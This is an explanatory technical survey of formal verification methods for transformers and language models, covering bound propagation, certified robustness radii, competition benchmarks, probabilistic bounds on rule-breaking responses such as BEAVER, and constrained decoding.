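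Linear bounds keep track of this. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When these are added, x cancels and leaves 1, so the margin is at least 0.2 and the proof succeeds. In a full network, the verifier puts a straight line or a plane above and below every nonlinear operation and substitutes one layer into the next, until a linear function A·x + b of the embeddings bounds the margin from below. The minimum of that function over a ball around x₀ is

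A·x₀ + b − ε‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the ordinary length of A for an ℓ₂ ball, the sum of its absolute entries for an ℓ∞ ball, and its largest absolute entry for an ℓ₁ ball. For ℓ∞, this is the calculation behind the certified radius of the final vector, now applied to the whole network.

A negative lower limit proves nothing. Take

margin = 0.1 + max(0, x) − x/2

which is never below 0.1. Zero is a valid lower bound for max(0, x), and with it the lower limit on the margin is 0.1 − x/2, or −0.4 at x = 1. The real margin at x = 1 is 0.6, so running the model there reveals no error. The bound is lowest at a point where the approximation is poor, not necessarily where the model is wrong. For this reason bound propagation returns "proved" or "unknown", but never a counterexample.

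Choosing a better line can prove a property that was previously "unknown". Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below max(0, x), so it can be used to compute a lower bound. Setting α = 1 also gives a lower bound of −0.4, this time at x = −1. Setting α = 1/2 makes the x terms cancel and gives a lower bound of 0.1, which is positive and therefore proves the property.

To measure how much change a model tolerates, researchers repeat the calculation for different values of ε and report the largest one for which the proof succeeds. This certified radius is a lower bound on the largest change the model actually tolerates.

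### One attention step

Attention is harder to bound than an ordinary layer because it multiplies numbers that all depend on the changed input. Suppose a head reads two positions whose scores lie in the ranges 1 to 1.2 and 0 to 0.2. The first weight is smallest when its own score is 1 and the other is 0.2:

1 / (1 + exp(0.2 − 1)) ≈ 0.690

The first weight is largest, about 0.769, when the scores are 1.2 and 0. The two weights sum to 1, so the second lies between 0.231 and 0.310.

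Now suppose the value at both positions is exactly 1. The head's output is also 1, however the weights change. A verifier that treats the two weights as independent adds their lower limits to get 0.92 and their upper limits to get 1.08. If a later layer requires an output of at least 0.95, the verifier can't prove that the head meets this requirement, even though it always does.

The error matters just as much when the values differ slightly. With values of 1 and 0.9, using separate ranges gives an output between 0.898 and 1.048. The true range is 0.969 to 0.977, about one nineteenth as wide. The next layer starts with the wider range, which makes its own approximations looser too.

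The remedy is to require the weights to sum to one. Wei, Wu and colleagues point out in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) that the first verifier for transformers did not use this constraint, and that Bonaert and colleagues recognised its value in 2021. Bonaert's method represents sets of vectors as a variant of zonotopes, in which several numbers can share the same unknown. In the example, one could write the weights as 0.729 + 0.039e and 0.271 − 0.039e, with e between −1 and 1. When both values are 1, e cancels and the output is exactly 1.

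### Certified radii since 2020

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented that first verifier in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They trained models with one to three layers to classify reviews as positive or negative, using Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. The models had four attention heads and vectors of length 256, and their layer normalisation did not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows average ℓ₂ radii when one word changes, over ten test sentences per model. The last column gives the distance from the original word to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the model's answer when substituted for it.

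| Data | Layers | Certified with ranges only | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With ranges alone, each extra layer shrinks the certified radius by a factor of several hundred or more. Linear bounds are far better, but they also loosen with depth. On Yelp, the certified radius falls by a factor of almost seven between one layer and three, while the distance to the nearest harmful word stays about the same. The approximation therefore probably causes most of the fall, although deeper models could also be more sensitive to vectors that correspond to no word. When two words could change at once, the three-layer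 Yelp model's average certified radius was 0.035.

Shi and colleagues also had to limit the computation time. Every output position in an attention layer depends on every input position, so tracing each bound back through the network involves all pairs of positions. They instead express the bounds at each attention layer directly in terms of the few words that may change, and trace backwards only through the other layers. In a test on smaller Yelp models, this took 26 seconds instead of 140 and lowered the average ℓ₂ radius only from 0.947 to 0.946.

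The radii also give some information about how a model works, because a small radius for a word suggests that the answer depends heavily on it. On SST, where people had rated the sentiment of each word, Shi and colleagues found that the words with the smallest radii, relative to the length of their vectors, had stronger sentiment on average than words selected using gradients. The words with the largest radii were almost all neutral.

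Wei and colleagues improved the bounds on softmax. Earlier methods computed separate linear bounds for the exponentials and the division and combined them, so the errors accumulated. Wei and colleagues derived curved bounds for softmax as a whole, then replaced each with a tangent plane. Suppose the difference between two scores ranges from −2 to 2. When the scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5. The older bounds at that point are 0.206 and 0.912, and the best new ones are 0.324 and 0.665.

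How much tighter softmax bounds help depends on the model. For the largest of three attention networks that recognise handwritten digits, the share of 500 test images certified against changes of about four brightness levels rose from 42.0% to 70.8%. For a transformer trained on SST sentences, the best improvement was from 26.4% to 28.2% on the largest region, and there was no improvement on the smallest. The softmax bounds were evidently not the main obstacle for that transformer. Wei and colleagues left tighter bounds on the products in attention to future work.

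### Refining the products

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, published in May 2026, presents a method called BuFFeT that includes linear upper bounds on the products in attention scores. For example, if a query coordinate q lies between 1 and 3 and a key coordinate k lies between 2 and 4, then q − 1 and 4 − k are both nonnegative, and so is their product. Multiplying out (q − 1)(4 − k) ≥ 0 gives the upper bound qk ≤ 4q + k − 4. Multiplying 3 − q by k − 2 gives a second bound in the same way, qk ≤ 2q + 3k − 6.

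qk ≤ 4q + k − 4

qk ≤ 2q + 3k − 6

Shi and colleagues always use the first plane. Each plane is exact at three corners of the region and wrong by 4 at the fourth:

| q | k | True product | First plane | Second plane | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The smaller of the two planes at each point would be the tightest bound, but it has a crease where the planes meet. If the verifier kept both planes for every product, the number of combinations would grow exponentially. The paper's idea is to write the smaller one as

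first − max(0, first − second)

The maximum is the ReLU function used in ordinary networks, and researchers already have good linear bounds for it. Replacing the maximum with α × (first − second), where α is between 0 and 1, gives a mixture of the two planes. Every such mixture is a valid upper bound, and the same method gives lower bounds.

BuFFeT comes in two versions. The quicker one, r-BuFFeT, sets each α to 0 or 1 by a rule borrowed from feed-forward networks. The rule finds the range of first − second and chooses the line that leaves less area between itself and the ReLU. If q and k vary independently, the range is always symmetrical (−4 to 4 in the example), so both lines leave the same area and the rule does not determine α. The paper's formula treats q and k as independent, so in practice the choice must depend on tighter ranges, on rounding or on how the program breaks ties.

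The other version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts all the α values together to raise the lower bound on the margin, using the same gradient methods that train neural networks. It stops as soon as the bound is positive. Every α it tries gives valid bounds, so a poor search can miss a proof but cannot produce a false one, apart from rounding errors.

The evaluation tested ten models on 140 tasks each, with changes to a single word measured in the ℓ₁ norm. Eight of the models were transformers trained on SST or Yelp, with one, two, three or six layers, eight heads and vectors of length 512. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained language model with four layers. The baseline was Shi and colleagues' method.

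With one layer, all three methods certified similar radii. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. However, r-BuFFeT sometimes did worse than the baseline, particularly on TinyBERT and the six-layer Yelp model, while o-BuFFeT did worse on only one of the 1,400 tasks.

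The optimisation takes much longer. The table gives the average time in seconds to find one certified radius on two graphics processors.

| Model | Data | Baseline | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | SST | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 3 layers | SST | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | SST | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| 6 layers | Yelp | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| TinyBERT | SST | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |
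| TinyBERT | Yelp | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

The 140 tasks for the six-layer SST model take 973.5 seconds each, or about 38 hours in total. The paper argues that o-BuFFeT should scale to more complex models because its time relative to the baseline does not increase with depth. But the baseline takes 190 times as long for six layers as for one.

Some of this time may be avoidable. In one example, the search began with random values of α and needed about 600 steps to match the baseline's limit on the margin. The o-BuFFeT paper suggests starting from the baseline's values instead. In another example, the baseline could not prove robustness, but o-BuFFeT succeeded after about 800 steps.

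All three methods report lower bounds, so a radius 3.6 times as large may still be far below the true one.

### Transformers in the verification competitions

Tools that enter VNN-COMP usually combine bound propagation with a gradient search for counterexamples and with branch and bound. When the bounds cannot show whether the property holds in a region, branch and bound splits the region into smaller parts, where the linear bounds fit more closely. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, max(0, x) equals x, so no approximation is needed.

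*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperSimple, an entrant that used only the gradient search and bound propagation, proved 544 properties in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which also splits regions, proved 1,982. Splitting alone doesn't explain the difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN has many other refinements.

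Transformers are a small part of the competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that two of the seven tools in the final 2025 ranking, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, listed transformers as a supported architecture. In 2026, at least six of the 13 tools entered the benchmark for vision transformers, which classify images by treating patches of each image as tokens. This benchmark supplied 200 of the 3,618 problems.

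The two models have two and three layers, three attention heads and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation and classify only about 60% of unmodified images correctly. For each problem, a tool has 100 seconds to determine whether the model's answer stays the same when every colour value may change by one level out of 255.

The benchmark's designers removed images for which a strong attack changed the answer, and also those that a basic bound-propagation method could already prove. The share of problems a tool solves therefore doesn't estimate how often such models are robust. As Ladner and colleagues note, the benchmark is also a weak test of soundness. A faulty tool that always answered "proved" would probably be right nearly every time. The overall ranking is even less informative about transformers because it adds up scores from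 many kinds of network.

### Changes that alter the length

Using a ball around each word's embedding assumes that every word stays in its position. Deleting a word moves each later word forward, so position 7 may now hold the word that was at position 8. A ball around the original vector at position 7 would have to be large enough to contain the next word's vector too, which would make the bounds useless.

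ARC-Tran, a verifier for decoder-only transformers, handles insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni presented it in 2024 in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*. An RNN, or recurrent neural network, updates a running state token by token. Attention can also be computed this way. For a given query, a program can go through the tokens, updating the sum of exp(score) and the sum of exp(score) × value, and then divide the second sum by the first to get the head's output.

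A verifier can use this structure to check many edited versions of a sentence at once. For each position and each number of deletions so far, it keeps one range for the running totals. The number of deletions also determines each remaining token's new position, so the verifier can add the right position vector. There are about 79 million ways to delete at most five of 100 tokens, but only 600 combinations of a position and a number of deletions.

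Robustness to deletions is not always desirable. Deleting an approved value can make a correct message break the key-value rule, so the region should include only edits that leave the correct decision unchanged.

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) study inputs with a fixed beginning and a variable ending in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*. They call a model overwhelmed by a string s if its output on s followed by a string t is the same for every t up to a given length. Their algorithm tries to prove this for a given model and string without running the model on every t.

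A single attention head shows how this can happen. Suppose s has 1,000 tokens with scores of at least 0, and t has ten tokens with scores of at most 1. The share of attention that goes to t is then at most

10 × e / (1,000 + 10 × e) ≈ 2.6%

If all the values lie between −1 and 1, the ten free tokens can move each coordinate of the head's output by only about 0.05 from what s alone would give. If the margin is large enough, no choice of t can change the answer. The proof must also cover the direct path from the last token's vector to the output, which bypasses attention. Stambler and colleagues tested their algorithm on a single-layer transformer.

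For some requirements, a robustness proof supplies a counterexample. If a filter accepts every continuation of some string s, it also accepts s followed by a lone key, a message that breaks the key-value rule.

### What an embedding ball contains

The main objection to embedding balls is that they may poorly represent real changes to text. Few points in the embedding space are word vectors, so a small ball may contain no word except the original, and a good synonym may lie well outside it. A paraphrase with a different word order or length does not correspond to a small change in the original vectors. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* acknowledges this weakness in its own problem definition and says that direct application to language may have limited practical value.

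The figures from Shi and colleagues support the objection. To find the nearest harmful word, they tried every word in the vocabulary at one position, which determines exactly whether any single replacement there changes the output. In the three-layer Yelp model, the nearest harmful replacement they found was 1.09 away on average, whereas the certified ball had a radius of 0.072. The ball adds protection only against vectors that are not words, which matters only if an attacker can feed vectors directly into the model.

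One reply is that many transformers take continuous inputs, such as images, sound and sensor measurements. Small numerical changes to these inputs are realistic disturbances, and a ball or a box describes them naturally.

For text, a better region is built from the changes of interest. If these are synonym substitutions, the region can be the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and its synonyms. In two dimensions, suppose the original word is at (0, 0) and its synonyms are at (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.4). The smallest box has an area of 0.16, while the smallest ℓ∞ ball around the original that contains both synonyms has an area of 0.64. With one such box at each position, a single proof covers every combination of the listed words. This gives bound propagation a clear advantage over trying every version of a sentence when there are trillions.

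The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP applies the same idea to whole sentences. Its sentences come from two datasets, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical queries. The designers generated variants by changing characters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases. Sentence-BERT, an existing model, converted each variant into a vector, and the region to verify is the smallest box around the vectors. Because each sentence becomes one vector of fixed length, the variants can differ in length and word order. The verifier must prove that a classifier assigns the whole box to the correct class.

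These boxes are guaranteed to contain the real paraphrases that somebody generated, but a new paraphrase may fall outside. A box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. If it does, proving that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box also proves that it gets that sentence wrong.

The proof also doesn't cover the transformer, Sentence-BERT. In safeNLP, the tools verify only the small classifier that takes Sentence-BERT's embeddings as input, which has two layers and about 4,000 parameters. To guarantee anything about a sentence that hasn't been embedded yet, one would also have to prove where Sentence-BERT places it.

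## Bounding the probability that a language model breaks a rule

Bound propagation has so far handled classifiers with a few layers. For a language model with billions of parameters, a verifier can instead bound the probability that the response to one fixed prompt breaks the rule. The verifier no longer searches over all prompts, but it also doesn't have to encode attention or softmax as constraints, because it runs the model normally and uses its next-token probabilities.

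Let P be the probability that a response, sampled at random from the model, obeys the rule. Listing all the responses and adding up the probabilities of those that obey the rule would give P, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁶⁵ responses of 32 tokens, too many to list. Fairly few responses often account for most of the probability, so a verifier can check those and count the rest as unknown.

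### Searching the tree of responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025; revised late 2026) arranges the possible responses in a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. The probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it never rises as the response gets longer. The user supplies the model, the prompt and an oracle, a deterministic program that checks whether a complete response obeys the rule.

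BEAVER repeatedly takes the most probable branch that it has not yet settled:

- If the response on that branch is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every next token, and adds a new branch for each.
- If the response is complete, the oracle checks it, and BEAVER records it as compliant or violating.

The lower bound on P is the total probability of the compliant responses found so far. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the violating responses found so far. The difference between the two bounds is the total probability of the unsettled branches. Both bounds hold after every step, so the user can stop at any time.

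Otherwise, the search stops when no unsettled branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that expands one branch per run of the model can reach this point in fewer runs. Any such verifier has to expand every unfinished response more probable than ε, and a search that takes the most probable branch first expands only those. At any given length, fewer than 1/ε partial responses have a probability above ε, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. With a limit of 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, the search therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs, regardless of the size of the vocabulary or the network.

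The tolerance limits the probability of each unsettled branch, but not their total probability. In a toy example from the paper, a model responds with shell commands to a request to list files, and the rule forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or touch the password file. With a tolerance of 0.08, the search stops after eight runs with P between 0.58 and 0.91. The gap of 0.33 is the total probability of the unsettled branches, each of which has a probability of at most 0.06.

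If no later token can repair a violation, BEAVER can reject a whole branch as soon as the violation occurs. In the toy example, this saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. For real vocabularies, BEAVER also discards the least likely tokens at each step and counts their probability as unsettled, which keeps the bounds valid.

### Bounds for the key-value rule

For the key-value rule, the oracle is the three-state automaton. Suppose that, for some prompt, the model ends its response without a key with probability 0.4 and emits a key with probability 0.6. After the key, it emits an approved value with probability 0.95 and then ends the response, or emits an unapproved token with probability 0.03. The remaining 0.02 is unexplored and might belong to tokens that begin a longer value, which may or may not be approved.

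| Response | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ends without a key | 0.400 | Compliant |
| Key, approved value, end | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.570 | Compliant |
| Key, unapproved token | 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 | Violating |
| Key, unexplored continuation | 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 | Unsettled |

The probability of compliance is at least 0.400 + 0.570 = 0.970 and at most 1 − 0.018 = 0.982. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the lower bound reaches the level the user requires, risky if the upper bound is below that level, and open otherwise.

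| Required probability of compliance | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Safe | The lower bound, 0.970, is high enough |
| 0.975 | Open | The level lies between the bounds |
| 0.99 | Risky | Even the upper bound, 0.982, is too low |

Further search can settle the middle case. If more than 0.007 of the unsettled 0.012 turns out to violate the rule, the prompt is risky; otherwise it is safe.

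With this rule, establishing compliance usually takes more work than finding a violation. Once the model writes an unapproved token after a key, every continuation breaks the rule. A response with an approved value can't be counted as compliant until it ends, because the model might write another key. BEAVER counts a response that reaches the length limit as complete, so the oracle must not treat a key just before the cut-off as a violation.

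### Results for models of 4 to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the first, the model completed a list of names and email addresses, and a response broke the rule if it contained a real address from the leaked emails of the energy company Enron. In the second, the model continued C or C++ code, and a pattern-matching tool checked for insecure lines. In the third, the model finished a sentence, and a response broke the rule if a classifier called Detoxify scored any beginning of the response 0.5 or higher for toxicity.

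Each task had 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary request with a system prompt written to provoke violations. Responses could have up to 16 tokens in the first task and 32 in the others. The budget was 500 model runs per prompt with a tolerance of 0.01 for the addresses, and 2,500 runs with a tolerance of 0.001 for the other two tasks. The required level was 0.9 throughout. The table combines the results for all five models.

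| Task | Average runs per prompt | Risky | Safe | Open | Open with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 19 | 51% | 43% | 6% | 6% |
| Insecure code | 1,139 | 39% | 14% | 46% | 59% |
| Toxicity | 538 | 65% | 15% | 21% | 78% |

The last column shows a baseline that draws responses at random. The baseline's bounds are also sound, because it adds the exact probability of each new response to the compliant or the violating total. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline, with less than a quarter of the runs. This is the paper's headline figure, and the gains on the other tasks were much smaller. BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many risky prompts for insecure code and about the same number for email addresses, although the baseline needed 13 times as many runs on the email task.

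Early rejection probably explains part of this pattern. On toxicity, BEAVER runs the classifier after every token and rejects all continuations of a toxic beginning at once. The baseline subtracts only the probability of each complete response it samples. On email addresses, BEAVER checks only complete responses, and the two methods give nearly the same verdicts.

A required level of 0.9 is not strict, because a prompt counts as "safe" even if the model breaks the rule in up to 10% of its responses to it, and as "risky" only above that. Certifying a level such as 0.999 would be much harder, because the search would have to find and check compliant responses that together make up 99.9% of the total probability. The search kept only the tokens that make up the top 99% of the probability at each step, so the discarded tokens alone could prevent such a proof.

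Most of the open verdicts arose because the search reached its tolerance with too much probability scattered over unlikely responses. On insecure code, 694 of the 1,500 combinations of model and prompt stayed open. The search used up its budget on 126 of these and reached the tolerance on the rest. For the smallest model, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the open prompts from 176 to 99 out of 300, but raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126.

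The verdicts apply to sampling at temperature 1 from the model's unmodified probabilities. Many deployed systems sample more narrowly. At temperature 0.7, with sampling limited to the most likely tokens, nine of the 300 insecure-code prompts remained undecided for the smallest model, compared with 144 at temperature 1. A verdict for one setting does not apply to another, so an engineer should verify the setting that users will get. With greedy decoding, each prompt has only one response, so running the model once shows whether it breaks the rule on that prompt.

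Rounding affects these results too. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a verification without changing anything, three to six of the 300 verdicts differed because the server returned slightly different probabilities. Each set of bounds is sound only for the probabilities the server returned in that run.

The most serious limit is response length. A safe verdict on the first 32 tokens doesn't cover the 33rd, and the number of responses that matter grows quickly as responses get longer. The method also needs the probability of every next token, so outsiders can't apply it to a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

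### Very rare violations

Sampling is particularly uninformative when violations are rare. If none of n random responses breaks the rule, the usual 95% confidence interval for the probability of a violation runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The upper end is about 0.0037 for 1,000 responses, and the lower end is zero for any n.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree for violations. They collect harmful and harmless responses to the prompt and subtract the average internal vector of the harmless responses from that of the harmful ones. The difference gives a direction associated with harmful text. Their search prefers branches that are probable and whose vectors point in this direction, and it adds up the probabilities of the violations it finds. Every violation in the total is real, so the total is a valid lower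 bound on the probability of a violation. A misleading direction can only make the search less efficient.

Such a bound can show that a model is unsafe, but never that it is safe. In the tests by Nazeri and colleagues, it was often above zero where sampling with the same number of tokens found no violations, though it was mostly below one in a million. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. For two models, it certified 12 and 13 of the insecure-code prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. The required level in this test was again 0.9, so the comparison does not show which method is better at finding the extremely rare violations that Nazeri and colleagues sought.

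### From one prompt to many

Each bound applies to a single prompt. To estimate the share of a whole population of prompts that BEAVER would certify as risky, Wadhwa and colleagues draw 300 at random, run BEAVER on each, and calculate a confidence interval. For example, BEAVER certified 155 of the 300 insecure-code prompts as risky for the Llama model, which gives a 95% interval of 46% to 57%.

Only the lower end of this interval applies to the true share of risky prompts, because the calculation counts open prompts as not risky. Of Llama's 300 prompts, 120 were open, so the true share could be far above 57%. On email addresses, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for every model, with 95% confidence. On toxicity, the lower ends ranged from 14% for the smallest model to 90% for Gemma.

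These percentages describe prompts that a program assembled from templates. For insecure code, the population consisted of 32 pieces of code with 128 system prompts each. A developer measuring the risk in ordinary use would have to sample from real traffic. Even then, the result would help little against an attacker, who can choose the worst prompt.

Models that write a chain of reasoning before they answer raise a similar problem, because the chain is usually too long to search. Wadhwa and colleagues sample chains at random and calculate bounds for the answer that follows each one. With one of their two reasoning models, 164 chains contained draft code that passed the security check, but for 80 of these the answer was certified risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the insecure code would go, and the answer added that line. The answer therefore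 completed the draft rather than contradicting it, but someone reading only the chain would have missed the risk.

### Verifying a truncated model

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a related tool called LLMCHECKER. At each step, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α, up to a maximum of k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a terminal state, where the text stops. The result is a finite Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Storm, an existing program for analysing such chains, then calculates the probability of an event, such as the text leaning towards male terms at some point.

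The user also supplies a function that assigns a whole number to every text. For the key-value rule, the number could be the state of the automaton, with 0 for "fine", 1 for "just after a key" and 2 for "violated". The user would then query the probability of ever reaching 2.

The size of the chain depends heavily on how predictable the model is. With α = 0.8, k = 15 and five new tokens after "The player won because", the chain for Gemma-7B had 94 states. The chain for Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. No text in the experiments had more than ten new tokens.

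Storm's answer is exact for the truncated model, but the terminal states can hold much of the probability. If every step keeps exactly 80%, only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% is left after five tokens. Gross and colleagues report a probability of 0.0365 that Mistral's text leans towards male terms. For the full model this is a lower bound, and the other 67% could in principle raise the true value to about 0.70. In a direct comparison with two new tokens and α = 0.9, the probability was 0.004 when at most nine tokens were kept per step and 0.005 with practically no limit.

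Truncation is especially a problem for safety because violations are often among the unlikely tokens. In the key-value example with α = 0.95, the approved values after the key alone reach 0.95, so the tool would discard every unapproved token. It would then report a probability of zero for a violation that occurs in at least 1.8% of responses. A result of zero therefore doesn't prove that the full model satisfies the rule. To get a valid upper bound, one could add the probability of the terminal states to the result, much as BEAVER does with the tokens it discards.

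### Enforcing the rule during generation

For a rule like this one, an engineer can also make violations impossible. In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before the model's next token is drawn, and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. After a key, it would allow only approved values, and it would also block the end token. If Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, each of them gets

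new probability = old probability / Z.

This takes little computation for a local rule, since the three-state automaton determines which tokens are allowed without extra runs of the model. The program only has to ensure that the length limit never cuts off a response directly after a key. Rules with more complicated structure take more computation at every step. No small automaton exists for a rule about toxicity, so a program would have to run a classifier on many possible continuations.

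Researchers disagree about whether such constraints make a model's answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that they do not, provided the constraints allow the correct answer. For a fixed prompt and a fixed chain of reasoning, masking divides the probability of the correct answer by a product of numbers Z, each at most 1, so that probability cannot fall. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and attribute most of the losses found in earlier work to differences in prompts and output formats. When the prompts and formats were the same, ruling out impossible answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four words, and the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. Most of the evidence for this kind of constraint comes from that task and a longer version of it, so the improvement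 may not extend to more open-ended writing.

Others object that masking distorts what the model would have written. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion is large when the model assigns little probability to the allowed tokens. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the ideal as keeping the relative probabilities of compliant responses unchanged, as if one sampled complete responses and discarded those that break the rule.

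Suppose instead that, after writing a key, the model produced an approved value with a probability of only 0.05. Throwing away responses that break the rule would leave a probability of 0.40 for responses without a key and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for those with a key and an approved value. After rescaling, about 93% of responses would have no key. Masking acts only after the model has written the key, so 60% of responses would still contain one. Those responses would obey the rule, but their values may well be wrong because the model gave them a low probability.

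Both arguments are mathematically correct because they compare masking with different things. Masking never makes a permitted correct answer less likely than it was in the unconstrained model, but it can leave that answer much less likely than the ideal method would. If the correct response here has no key, masking leaves its probability at 40%, while the ideal method would raise it to 93%. In the original example, where approved values have a probability of 0.95, the two methods give almost the same result.

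The effect also depends on the model. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a constraint that fits the target programming language helps a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter model. *GrammarRL* (2026) improved the quality of constrained greedy output by an average of 9.8 points over three tasks by training models to write well under a given constraint.

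Constrained decoding guarantees that the output follows the rule only while the mask is applied. It does not change the weights, so the guarantee is no evidence about how the model behaves without the mask. A company that runs its own model can keep the mask in place, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out, which is one reason Wadhwa and colleagues verify the unconstrained model. In the original example, between 1.8% and 3% of the unconstrained model's responses to the prompt would break the key-value rule.
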